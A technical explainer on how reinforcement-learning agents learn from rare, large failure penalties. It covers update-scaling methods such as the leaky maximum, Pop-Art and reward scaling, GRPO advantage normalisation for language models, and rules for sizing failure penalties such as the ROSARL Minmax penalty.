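- In each state, the average of |r|^(1+q) is finite, for some q above 0 and at most 1. With q = 1, the rewards have a finite variance. With a smaller q, the variance may be infinite.
- The mean reward in each state lies between −1 and 1.
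- The feature vectors have length at most 1, and some set of weights represents the true values exactly. The designer knows a radius that contains these weights, and the algorithm uses projection to stay within it.

For independently drawn states, the mean squared error of the value estimates after T steps shrinks at the following rates.

| Features | Threshold at step t | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
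| May be redundant | Proportional to t^(1/(1+q)) | T^(−q/(1+q)) |
| None redundant | t | T^(−q), or (log T)/T if q = 1 |

Cayci and Eryilmaz prove the first rate for consecutive steps from a single run, with an extra term that depends on how quickly the influence of the chain's starting state fades. If the features cannot represent the true values exactly, an approximation error remains.

Very extreme rewards make learning slow even with this method. At the first rate, reducing the mean squared error tenfold requires 100 times as many steps if q = 1, and about 3,000 times as many if q = 0.4.

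In an experiment with 64 states and γ = 0.9, Cayci and Eryilmaz added noise with infinite variance to the rewards. The error of ordinary TD learning did not shrink to zero and sometimes grew, even with a small learning rate, averaged weights and a limit on the length of the weight vector. With the same rewards, the version of TD learning with a growing threshold converged.

*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) summarises similar results for optimisation in general. Clipping or normalising updates provably helps gradient descent with very noisy data, and clipping fixes the poor convergence that two popular optimisers, Adam and AdaGrad, may otherwise have. But other proofs show that plain gradient descent can also converge at the best possible rate under a stronger assumption about the noise.

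A failure penalty of fixed size has a finite variance, so an isolated estimate does not need a growing threshold to reach the mean. A learning rate of 1/t is enough. Adding a threshold of t delays the result. In the risky-action example, a failure has an error of about −1,001, so the learner drops every penalty during the first 1,000 visits and estimates the action's value at 1. After that it counts them, and its expected estimate after t visits is

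−9.01 + 10,010/t

This falls below zero at about visit 1,111 and reaches about −8 at visit 10,000.

The example breaks the assumption that the mean reward is between −1 and 1. Dividing all rewards by 10 would satisfy it and also shorten the delay to about 100 visits, because the threshold does not shrink with the rewards.

The delay matters more for an agent that acts on its estimates than for one that only evaluates a fixed policy. In the original units, the agent would try the risky action about 1,100 times and fail about 11 times before switching. With an ordinary learner at α = 0.1, the first failure would lower an estimate of 1 to −99.1, and the learner would choose the safe action from then on, except when exploring.

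## What is learned when updates are divided by a running scale?

Dividing updates by a running scale limits how far a large penalty can move the weights. The estimates still settle at the mean as long as the scale barely changes when a penalty arrives. If penalties are so rare that the scale shrinks back between them, each one counts for far less than it should, and the agent may again accept a small chance of disaster.

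### When the mean stays the fixed point

Suppose a learner divides every update by a number s:

w ← w + αδφ/s

If s is constant, this is ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of α/s, so the fixed point stays where it was. It moves if s tends to be larger on the steps when a penalty arrives. Take the risky action that pays 1 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, and let s be k times as large on failures as on successes. The average update is zero when

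0.99(1 − Q) + (0.01/k)(−1,000 − Q) = 0

The estimate settles at the mean, −9.01, when k = 1, at −4.03 when k = 2, and at 0.90 when k = 100. The agent prefers the risky action to a safe one worth 0 once k exceeds about 10. In the extreme case, dividing by |δ| itself leads to the median.

The fixed point stays the same even if each weight has its own constant scale. At that point the average of δφᵢ is zero for every weight, and dividing by a constant leaves it at zero. Normalised least mean squares moves the fixed point because its divisor depends on the current features.

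### The leaky maximum

The current version of *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* replaces ObGD, which divides updates by the current error, with an optimiser that divides them by a running maximum. Elsayed and colleagues made the change because ObGD also divides by the summed size of the eligibility trace across the network. If d entries of the trace are equally large, each weight's step shrinks as 1/d, so large networks learn slowly.

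The new optimiser keeps a number v for each weight. Let u be the update before scaling, which is δφᵢ for a linear learner without traces. On each step,

v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + αu/v

where β is slightly below 1. An unusually large update raises v immediately, and v then decays by a factor of β per step. Since v is never smaller than |u|, no weight moves by more than α in one step. The Q-learning version uses α = 0.0003 and β = 0.99995.

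RMSProp, an older and widely used optimiser, divides by the square root of a running average of squared updates:

q ← ρq + (1 − ρ)u²

w ← w + αu/√q

Only a fraction 1 − ρ of the new update's square enters the average, so the divisor is too small when an update is suddenly large. The step can reach α/√(1 − ρ), which is 31.6α for ρ = 0.999. If updates usually have size 1 and one of size 500 arrives, q rises from 1 to about 251 and the weight moves by 31.6α. This is about 32 times an ordinary step, compared with 500 times under plain gradient descent and one under the leaky maximum.

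Elsayed and colleagues compare the leaky maximum with RMSProp, using matched decay rates, on a sequence of 250 random updates. Each update is at most 0.5 in size, except for four spikes of 10, −5, −10 and 5. The leaky maximum keeps every step within α, while RMSProp's steps can reach about 2.3α with fast decay (β = 0.9) and 7.1α with slower decay (β = 0.99). With the slower decay, the first spike also reduces the effect of the second. The leaky maximum is still about 6 fifty steps after the spike of 10, so the spike of −5 moves the weight by only 0.83α.

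On the fatal Pacman move, the unscaled updates are −250.5 for the food weight and −501 for the ghost weight. If each is the largest in magnitude so far for its weight, scaling makes both weights fall by α. With α = 0.1, the food weight goes from 4.0 to 3.9 and the ghost weight from −1.0 to −1.1. Unlike the ordinary update, the scaled update here does not depend on the size of the feature, so a feature of 0.01 would have moved its weight just as far.

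The penalty therefore spreads more evenly across moves. The harmless move toward food, with a ghost far off, loses 0.11 points while the fatal move loses 0.15. The harmless move thus loses 73% as much as the fatal one, compared with 48% under the ordinary update. If Pacman died on the same move repeatedly, with no ordinary rewards in between, the food weight would reach zero when the fatal move's estimate had fallen to −5, rather than −9 with ordinary updates.

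### What one spike does to later learning

After a spike, v stays high and makes ordinary steps smaller. At β = 0.99995 its half-life is ln 2/(−ln β), or about 13,863 steps. If ordinary updates all have size 1 and a spike has size 500, ordinary steps shrink from α to α/500, and they return to full size only after

ln 500/(−ln β) ≈ 124,000 steps

Over that period, the weight's ordinary steps add up to about 20,000 full-sized steps. RMSProp with ρ = 0.999 recovers sooner, with its divisor within 10% of the usual value after about 7,000 steps.

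In Pacman, one death would thus slow learning about food for more than 100,000 moves, even though it barely changed the food weight. This damage differs from the kind ordinary updates cause, because the agent keeps what it has learned but can hardly add to it.

The slowdown also keeps the estimates honest when failures recur. A penalty moves the weight by only α, but the ordinary updates around it shrink as well, so the balance between them can stay nearly right. How nearly depends on the time between failures. At n steps after a failure, the scale has fallen to βⁿ of its peak, so an ordinary error counts 1/βⁿ times as much as it would at the peak. If failures happen at random with probability p per step, and p is above 1 − β, the average of this factor over ordinary steps is p/(p − (1 − β)). Compared with ordinary rewards, a failure therefore keeps a fraction

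1 − (1 − β)/p = 1 − 0.00005/p

of its true weight. For rarer failures the formula no longer applies, because v often falls all the way to the size of ordinary updates. A failure then counts little more than one ordinary update. The table assumes that a failure's error is 500 times as large as an ordinary one and that α is small.

| Average steps between failures | Share of its true weight that a failure keeps |
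|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

The estimate depends on the number of steps between failures rather than the number of tries, because v decays on every step, whether or not the agent takes the action. Suppose no other situation uses the risky action's weight, and the rewards and probabilities stay the same. If the agent takes the action on every step, the estimate settles at −8.96, close to the true −9.01. If it takes the action once in 100 steps, the estimate settles at −4.03. If it takes the action once in 1,000 steps, the estimate settles close to 1, and the agent prefers the action to a safe one worth 0.

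When an agent correctly avoids the action, its estimate of the action's value becomes less accurate because it tries the action less often. With two actions and 1% random exploration, it would try the action once in 200 steps and fail once in 20,000. The estimate would drift up to about −0.3, barely low enough for the agent to keep avoiding the action. With four actions, the agent would try it half as often, and the estimate would eventually become positive. The agent would then return to the action until frequent failures lowered the estimate again.

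Shared weights can keep a rare penalty from being underweighted. If ghosts catch Pacman about every 200 moves, v stays close to its maximum for both weights. Even a much rarer kind of death then keeps about 99% of its true weight, as long as its updates are no larger than the usual fatal ones. But dividing by a nearly constant scale has the same effect as using a small learning rate, so each death still moves the food weight hundreds of times as far as an ordinary move does.

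### Dividing rewards by their running spread

Elsayed and colleagues also scale the rewards before computing the TD error. Their algorithm keeps a discounted sum of past rewards, U ← γU + r, which restarts with each episode, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of all values of U so far. It does not subtract the mean. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, subtracting the mean would turn every reward into 0 and remove the reason to finish quickly.

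For the simplest case, take γ = 0, so that U is just the latest reward. After n rewards of 0, a penalty of L arrives. The mean of the n + 1 rewards is −L/(n + 1), and the squared deviations from it add up to L²n/(n + 1). Dividing by n gives a variance of L²/(n + 1), so the scaled penalty is

−L/(L/√(n + 1)) = −√(n + 1)

Dividing by the running scale cancels the penalty's size, so the first penalty after 10,000 steps without one becomes about −100, whether its size was 10 or 1,000,000. If ordinary rewards vary, this holds only for penalties well above √n times the standard deviation of those rewards, where n is the number of steps before the penalty. The next table assumes 10,000 ordinary rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

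| First penalty | After scaling | Divisor for the next ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.95 | 1.005 |
| 100 | −70.7 | 1.41 |
| 500 | −98.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | −100.0 | 10,000 |

The cap on the scaled penalty rises with time, so a first failure after a million safe steps could still produce a scaled penalty of about −1,000. A penalty can also keep the divisor high for a long time. After a single penalty of 500, the divisor takes until about step 1.2 million to fall from 5.1 to 1.1.

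Meanwhile, the weights are still in the old units. A food weight of 4.0 that was correct before the penalty should now be about 0.8, because every later reward is 5.1 times smaller. Until new experience corrects the old weights, the agent overvalues what it learned before the penalty relative to what it learns afterwards.

This problem disappears if penalties keep coming. The running standard deviation includes all past data, so each new reward changes it less and less. Eventually every penalty keeps its true weight, however rare it is. The leaky maximum does not guarantee this, because v always decays at the same rate. Elsayed and colleagues also tried a running average that forgets old data, with a decay of 0.99999 per step, and found very similar performance on their tasks.

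They would prefer to divide by the spread of returns, which are the discounted sums of future rewards, but an agent that learns during an episode doesn't know its future rewards. They prove that U has the same variance as the return if episodes have a fixed length and the statistics of the rewards don't depend on the position in the episode. A penalty that ends the episode breaks the second condition. It enters U only once, just before U restarts, but it affects the return from every earlier step. If every episode lasts 100 steps and ends with a penalty of L, all other rewards are 0 and γ = 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.18L for the returns but only 0.10L for U.

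### Pop-Art and return-based scaling

The problem of outdated weights had an earlier solution. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, proposed to normalise the targets and correct the weights whenever the normalisation changes. Their method, Pop-Art, tracks the mean μ of the targets y and the mean m of their squares:

μ ← (1 − ξ)μ + ξy

m ← (1 − ξ)m + ξy²

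σ² = m − μ²

where ξ is the step size for these statistics. The learner then fits the normalised target (y − μ)/σ. The new target enters μ and σ before the learner uses it, so the normalised target can never exceed √((1 − ξ)/ξ) in size. With ξ = 0.0001 the limit is 100. This is the same algebra as for scaled rewards, with a window of about 1/ξ targets in place of the n past rewards.

Whenever σ changes to σ′, Pop-Art multiplies the weights of the network's last layer by σ/σ′ and adjusts the constant term, so that all predictions stay the same in the original units.

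For a linear learner, these two steps cancel. The prediction in original units is σ(w·φ) plus a constant. A normalised error of δ/σ moves w by αδφ/σ, so it moves σw by αδφ, the same update as in ordinary Q-learning. van Hasselt and colleagues prove more generally that Pop-Art is equivalent to leaving the last layer's updates unscaled and dividing the updates of all earlier layers by σ². A linear learner has no earlier layers, so with α = 0.1 the fatal move would still change Pacman's food weight to −21.05.

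Pop-Art does help in a neural network. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to convert binary numbers from 0 to 1,023 into their values, and every 1,000 samples they showed it the number 65,535. Plain gradient descent worked best with a learning rate so small that the network barely learned the ordinary numbers between appearances of the large one. Normalising the targets without correcting the weights allowed a learning rate ten times larger, but errors on ordinary numbers jumped after each large number. Pop-Art worked with the larger learning rate and without those jumps. RMSProp did about as well as plain gradient descent. The task was supervised learning, and the rare input always had the same target, so the network never had to average a large penalty with good outcomes.

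They then tested Pop-Art on 57 Atari games with a variant of DQN. Typical gradient sizes varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude without reward clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art instead of clipping. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. Its human-normalised score was higher by a median of 0.4% and a mean of 34%. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts for their large rewards, whereas clipping had reduced the reward for a ghost to no more than that for a pellet.

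Schaul and colleagues later proposed return-based scaling, which divides the TD error by

σ = √(V[R] + V[γ]·E[G²])

where V stands for variance, E for the mean, R for the reward and G for the return. The discount factor has a variance because they count it as 0 on the last step of an episode. The formula approximates how widely TD errors vary early in training. For the risky action, where every episode is one step long, σ is about 99.6. A failure then has a scaled error of about −9.95 at the fixed point and a success one of about +0.10. Failures are 99 times rarer, so the two balance, and the estimate stays at −9.01.

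They use statistics from all past data and warn that an unusually large reward must be included in σ before the agent learns from it, or the update could be enormous. They also argue against basing the scale on the errors themselves, because errors shrink as estimates improve and the scale then magnifies whatever noise remains. In a regression example where the correct weights were all zero, such a scale sped up learning at first but then repeatedly made the error jump about a thousandfold. The leaky maximum also follows the errors, but it changes each weight by at most α per step, so the error cannot jump that much in a single step.

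On 57 Atari games, return-based scaling made little difference to an agent that learned one set of Q-values. Schaul and colleagues think this was mainly because its optimiser, Adam, already rescales each weight's updates. When the same network learned ten sets of Q-values, with different discount factors and with or without reward clipping, scaling each set separately greatly improved performance. They ran each method only once per game.

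In *Asterix*, one of those games, the six-digit score counter resets at one million, which gives the agent an unintended single reward of −1,000,000. The best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. Pop-Art's performance collapsed repeatedly during training, which Schaul and colleagues attribute to its fast-moving statistics. Return-based scaling remained stable. This shows that training with a slow-moving scale can stay stable despite such a rare penalty, but not that the agent learns to avoid it.

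### Results without stored experience

Elsayed and colleagues combine the leaky maximum and reward scaling with normalised inputs, normalised network layers, sparse starting weights and eligibility traces. They call the combination Stream-X and apply it to several algorithms that learn from each experience once, including Q-learning and Sarsa. They test it on 58 Atari games for 200 million frames each and on 50 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, for 5 million steps each.

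The table shows median scores from one of their comparisons, scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result any method in the comparison achieved on the task. Stream-RAC is an actor-critic method, which means it learns a policy alongside the value estimates. SAC and PPO are standard control methods.

| Tasks | Method | Stores past experience? | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Stream-Sarsa | No | 0.975 |
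| Atari | DQN | Yes | 0.662 |
| Atari | Q-learning with a neural network | No | 0.148 |
| Atari | DQN reduced to one stored experience | No | below 0.001 |
| Control | Better of SAC and PPO on each task | Yes | 1.0 |
| Control | Stream-RAC | No | 0.519 |
| Control | PPO reduced to one stored experience | No | 0.072 |
| Control | SAC reduced to one stored experience | No | 0.044 |

The Stream-X methods used one group of settings per algorithm, while each method without stored experience used the best of 30 settings for each task, which makes the gap between them more impressive. A small version of the Q-learning method learned *Pong* from pixels on a microcontroller with 512 KB of memory, and won about 97% of its games by the end.

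Removing the ingredients one at a time showed that the importance of each depends on the task. Without the leaky maximum, learning on a four-legged robot called Ant became severely unstable. In the driving game *Enduro*, the leaky maximum was almost the only ingredient whose removal hurt the final score. Reward scaling mattered a lot in *Frostbite* but hardly at all in *Enduro*.

These scores measure overall performance on tasks where the agent meets most rewards and penalties many times. Neither these scores nor the earlier Atari results come from an experiment that tests whether the agent still chooses correctly as a disaster becomes rarer, though *Asterix* comes closest. The calculations above predict that an agent using the leaky maximum would choose wrongly when failures are more than a few tens of thousands of steps apart, and a benchmark average would not reveal this error.

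### The same division in language-model training

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model gives each one a reward. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it does not estimate Q-values. It directly raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to the answer's advantage:

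advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Here the scale comes from the current group alone. If one answer gets a penalty of L and the other G − 1 get 0, the group mean is −L/G and the standard deviation is L√(G − 1)/G. The penalised answer's advantage is

−(L(G − 1)/G)/(L√(G − 1)/G) = −√(G − 1)

and every other answer gets +1/√(G − 1). In a group of eight these are −2.65 and +0.38, whether the penalty was 1 or 1,000. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. The formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) then gives −(G − 1)/√G, or −2.47 for eight answers.

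Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that the same limits hold when the other rewards differ, and that the differences among the other answers' advantages vanish as the penalty grows. Suppose four of the eight answers are correct and get 1, three are wrong and get 0, and one gets −1,000. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.379 and the wrong ones 0.376, so GRPO encourages wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. Unlike the leaky maximum, GRPO computes a new scale for each group, so the penalty doesn't affect how later groups are scaled.

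The division can also reverse a decision about risk. Suppose a model can give a risky answer, with the same rewards as the risky action, or a safe answer that always earns 0. It currently picks each half the time. In about 96% of groups of eight, no answer fails, and GRPO favours the risky answers. In the rest, a single failed answer has an advantage of −2.65, however large the penalty is. If the model's only parameter is the log-odds of the risky answer, the average push toward risk is about 70 times as strong as the push away from it. Without the division, the average update correctly favours the safe answer, but with it, the group would need between 500 and 600 answers for that to happen.

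### Dropping or changing the division

Researchers have mostly criticised the division for another reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because rewards in those groups vary little. They call this a question-level difficulty bias and propose Dr. GRPO, which uses the reward minus the group mean and nothing else. (It also removes a division by answer length, which made long wrong answers cheaper than short ones.)

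Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the division changes when rewards are 0 or 1. Let c be the probability of a correct answer. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average of c over all prompts, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √c. An improvement in c then counts in proportion to

1/√(c(1 − c))

which is 2 at c = 0.5 and about 4.6 at c = 0.05 or 0.95. On the success rates of an existing model on 215,608 mathematics problems, the division would raise the share of the total update that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the change was smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

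Dividing by the standard deviation makes lopsided groups count for more than they otherwise would, but still for less than even ones. Bay and Yearick prove that, with the division, the update for a whole group is proportional to its standard deviation, which is 0.33 for a seven-to-one split and 0.5 for an even one. Without the division, the update is proportional to the variance, which is 0.11 for the seven-to-one split and 0.25 for the even one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, repeats a common description of the bias, that the division puts the most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided because a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation. This is true of the one unusual answer in such a group, which gets an advantage of 2.65 in size, but not of the group as a whole.

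The extra weight can be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A group whose answers all get the same reward produces no update with or without the division. If 1% of answers to a prompt fail and the rest earn equal rewards, 92% of groups of eight contain no failure and so produce no update.

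For large penalties, dropping the division restores the correct average but also removes the limit on the update. In the group with one reward of −1,000, the advantage of the penalised answer would be −875.5 instead of −2.65. With rewards of 0 and 1, dropping the division makes the advantages smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when only one answer in a group is correct, they become nearly three times smaller in a group of eight and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. A designer who removes the division therefore usually has to choose a new learning rate.

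Experiments on dropping the division have had different results, apparently because the rewards differ. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved both quality and diversity when another model scored the answers. Such scores are noisy, and if they are close together, dividing by their small spread magnifies the noise. With sparse, noise-free rewards, dropping the division made little difference.

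*GDPO* (2026) reports training a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the right output format. Over five runs, the final model used the correct format 76% of the time with GRPO and 0% without the division, although average accuracy was nearly the same, at 30% and 29%. Normalising each reward separately raised correct formatting to 81% and average accuracy to 33%. With several rewards, the division evidently did more than introduce a bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that another bias, caused by leaving out unanimous groups, remains after the division.

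Other proposed methods divide by a scale that is less sensitive to outliers. *MC-GRPO* (2026) subtracts the median reward and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rewards from their median. A single extreme reward has little influence on either, so the other answers remain distinguishable, but nothing limits the advantage of the extreme answer.

Li and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when all answers in a group share one scale. If the reference point ignores the outlier, either the outlier's advantage grows without limit or the differences among the other answers vanish. Their solution is to bound each reward's distance d from the reference point before scaling, by replacing it with

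d/√(1 + (d/κ)²)

This is a smooth form of clipping at κ. In the example with four correct answers, three wrong ones and one reward of −1,000, a reference point of 0.5 and κ = 10 would give advantages of +0.14, −0.14 and −2.80. The gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is about 90 times as large as under GRPO. Li and colleagues report consistent improvements over a close relative of GRPO in mathematical reasoning, summarisation and tool use. But as with clipped Q-learning, a penalty of 1,000,000 would give almost the same advantages as one of 1,000.

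## How large does a failure penalty need to be?

To make an agent reject a risky action, the penalty must exceed the action's gain divided by its probability of failure. If the action fails one time in a million, the penalty must be about a million times the gain. Learning accurately from such a penalty requires a tiny learning rate and more than a hundred million tries. When failure is certain to follow soon, a penalty about ten times the largest ordinary reward can be enough.

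### Gain against risk

Suppose an action gains g compared with a safe alternative, but with probability p it also leads to a failure that costs L. Its average advantage is g − pL, so an agent that maximises expected reward rejects the action only if

pL > g, or L > g/p

If the agent receives the gain only when it doesn't fail, the condition becomes L > g(1 − p)/p. The earlier risky action has a gain of 1 and fails 1% of the time, so the penalty must exceed 99 instead of 100. The difference is negligible when failures are rare.

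The highest risk that the agent will tolerate for a gain g is thus g/L, where L is the penalty. In Pacman, a pellet earns 10 points and death loses 500, so the limit for one pellet would be a 2% risk of death if the game continued afterward. Because death ends the game, Pacman also loses the V points it could expect to earn by surviving. The total loss is then L + V, and with V = 500 the limit falls to 1%.

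If the agent loses points on every remaining step, V is negative, and part of the penalty only offsets the points it avoids losing by failing early. Discounting also weakens a delayed penalty. If the failure comes T steps after the action, the penalty must exceed g/(pγᵀ), which is 2.7 times g/p for γ = 0.99 and T = 100.

### What a small tolerated risk does to the learning rate

Let q be the highest risk the designer will tolerate for a gain of g, so L = g/q. The hardest decisions are about actions whose risk is close to q. For a small learning rate, the standard deviation of an isolated estimate is about L√(αp/2), and with p = q this becomes

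(g/q)√(αq/2) = g√(α/(2q))

To keep this noise below a tenth of the gain, α must be at most 0.02q, so the maximum learning rate shrinks in proportion to the tolerated risk.

| Tolerated risk q | Penalty for g = 1 | Largest learning rate | Visits to remove 90% of a starting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.0002 | 11,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.00002 | 115,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.000002 | 1.15 million |
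| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00000002 | 115 million |

At these learning rates, each penalty lowers the estimate by only αL = 0.02g, whatever its size, so a single penalty no longer dominates the weights. But in every row of the table the agent has to fail about 115 times, because it can estimate the risk of failure only by failing.

Learning can be faster when the decision is clear-cut. An action that fails ten times as often as the designer tolerates has an average advantage of −9g, so noise of 3g would rarely make the estimated advantage positive. The learning rate can then be 1.8q, which is 90 times higher but still shrinks in proportion to q.

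### When failure is certain but delayed

These ratios are huge because failure is rare. If an action always leads to failure, the penalty only has to outweigh the reward the agent can collect before failing.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if failure hasn't happened yet but no action can prevent it. For example, a car may be driving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. They assume that the world is deterministic and that every irrecoverable state leads to failure within H steps.

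In their formulation, the agent never leaves a failure state and receives −C on every step there. This is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) on arrival. In the best case, an agent that takes a fatal action receives the highest ordinary reward, r_max, for H steps and then −C forever. Its total is at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe forever, so even with the lowest ordinary reward on every step it receives r_min/(1 − γ). The fatal action is always worse if the first total is below the second, which requires

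C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed about 0.106 per step, or 10.6 in total. As a check, ten rewards of 1 are worth 9.56 after discounting, and a penalty of 10.57 that arrives ten steps later discounts to the same size.

The bound grows exponentially with the delay. For H = 100 the total is about 173, and for H = 500 it is about 15,100. The bound also depends on the level of the rewards, not just their range. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the total for H = 10 rises from 10.6 to 110.6, because the return from staying safe could now be as low as −100.

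The result applies to exact Q-values. Even with a penalty above the bound, a linear learner could choose wrongly if its features don't distinguish a fatal action from a harmless one.

Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that learns to predict the environment, simulates ten steps ahead, and trains a neural network on both real and simulated experience. After each episode, it recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, with γ = 0.99 and five runs per method. Failure meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. They removed the usual bonus for each step a robot stays upright, because losing that bonus is itself a penalty for falling.

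Their algorithm matched or exceeded the returns of four safety methods that don't predict the environment, with a fraction of the failures. The algorithm it was based on, which corresponds to C = 0, learned about as efficiently but failed more often. When they set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures, but returns rose more slowly.

They also sketch an extension to environments with random outcomes. An action counts as safe if the agent can keep the probability of ever failing below p. Any other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least f. Part of the resulting bound is divided by fγᴴ − p, so the bound works only when dangerous actions are clearly riskier than safe ones. With p = 0.01, f = 0.5 and the numbers above, the penalty must exceed about 124 in total, twelve times the deterministic figure.

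However, if f were larger than p, the divisor would be negative and no positive penalty would satisfy the inequality. The extension also works only if no action has a risk between the safe and dangerous levels, because no penalty can separate a risk just below the threshold from one just above it if the riskier action has a much higher reward.

### The Minmax penalty

A designer may want the agent to minimise the probability of failure regardless of what it gives up. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose a penalty for this purpose. They study undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe terminal state, and set the reward for entering an unsafe one just below

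(R_min − R_max) · D/K

or just below R_min, if that is lower. Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to termination from any state under any policy that eventually terminates. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, they find the state where the probabilities of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

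The formula is a worst-case version of the rule that pL must exceed g. Switching to a safer policy lowers ordinary rewards by at most about (R_max − R_min)D, and it lowers the probability of failure by at least K in some state. A penalty above (R_max − R_min)D/K therefore makes the switch worthwhile.

Taken literally, the definition gives K = 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, for example when they take different safe routes to the same goal. The formula is useful only if K is computed without such pairs.

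Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a chain of four states as an example. From the start state, the first action leads to a middle state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p. The second action reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − p on each step and otherwise stays put. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that entering the unsafe state gives the penalty instead.

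Suppose p is below one half, so the first action is safer. The longest expected time is D = 2. The two actions end safely with probabilities 1 − p and p, so K = 1 − 2p. The Minmax penalty therefore has size 2/(1 − 2p).

The agent prefers the safer first action once the penalty exceeds the average reward lost on the trip through the middle state, which is 1 + 1/(1 − p), or (2 − p)/(1 − p). This is because the first action is more likely than the second to lead to the trip, and the second is more likely to lead to the penalty by the same amount, 1 − 2p.

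| Failure probability p of the safer action | K | Minmax penalty | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 100 | 2.96 |

As p approaches one half, the Minmax penalty grows without limit, but a penalty of 3 would always be enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state a theorem that any penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The chain is a counterexample, since a penalty of 5 works at p = 0.4. They also note that a penalty of 1/K is enough when p is close to one half. Their formula is better read as a safe upper estimate, which can be far too large when actions have little effect on the outcome. The excess matters for a linear learner because every failure moves the weights in proportion to the penalty.

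### Letting the agent estimate the penalty

D and K are hard to measure because they involve every possible policy. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent track its highest and lowest estimated state values and use the difference between them as the penalty. This replaces (R_max − R_min)D and leaves out K.

The penalty then depends on estimates that it has itself lowered. Suppose the agent's highest state value is 1, and from its worst state it fails with probability p and also loses 1 point in ordinary rewards on average. The lowest value is −1 − pL, so the penalty settles where

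L = 1 + 1 + pL, or L = 2/(1 − p)

This is 4 for p = 0.5 and 20 for p = 0.9. If failure from that state is certain, the equation has no solution, and the penalty keeps growing as the estimates move toward it. An irrecoverable state, like the speeding car's, could therefore cause problems, at least in theory.

In the first experiment, a tabular Q-learner crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. It receives +1 at the goal and −0.1 per step. With probability 0.25 (the slip probability), a random action replaces the chosen one. The learning rate and exploration rate were both 0.1, and results were averaged over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. The experiment compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5 with the agent's own estimate of the penalty. Small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies that ended episodes early, and large ones slowed convergence. The agent's estimate gave a good balance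 between safety and convergence speed.

They then varied the slip probability. Without slipping, the agent reliably avoided the lava with a relatively small penalty. With more slipping, it estimated a larger penalty and learned longer, safer routes. Failures still became more common, because the agent starts next to the lava and can slip into it whichever action it chooses.

The other experiments used neural networks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazard, and a collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, the estimated penalty led to far fewer collisions than ordinary training with a penalty of 1, and fewer than two methods that limit the expected number of collisions. Returns were lower, partly because the robot also earned reward for moving towards the goal, which favours direct routes. In a simpler task with a single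 large pillar, failure rates and returns were similar across several slip probabilities, with five runs at each. In a later poster, also titled *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), the agent chose a short or a long safe route depending on the noise.

Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the practical rule of using the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values in the most recent version of this work, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. They stress that the rule adds no settings for the designer to tune, and report that agents learn safe policies in complex continuous control tasks.

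### Do larger penalties slow learning down?

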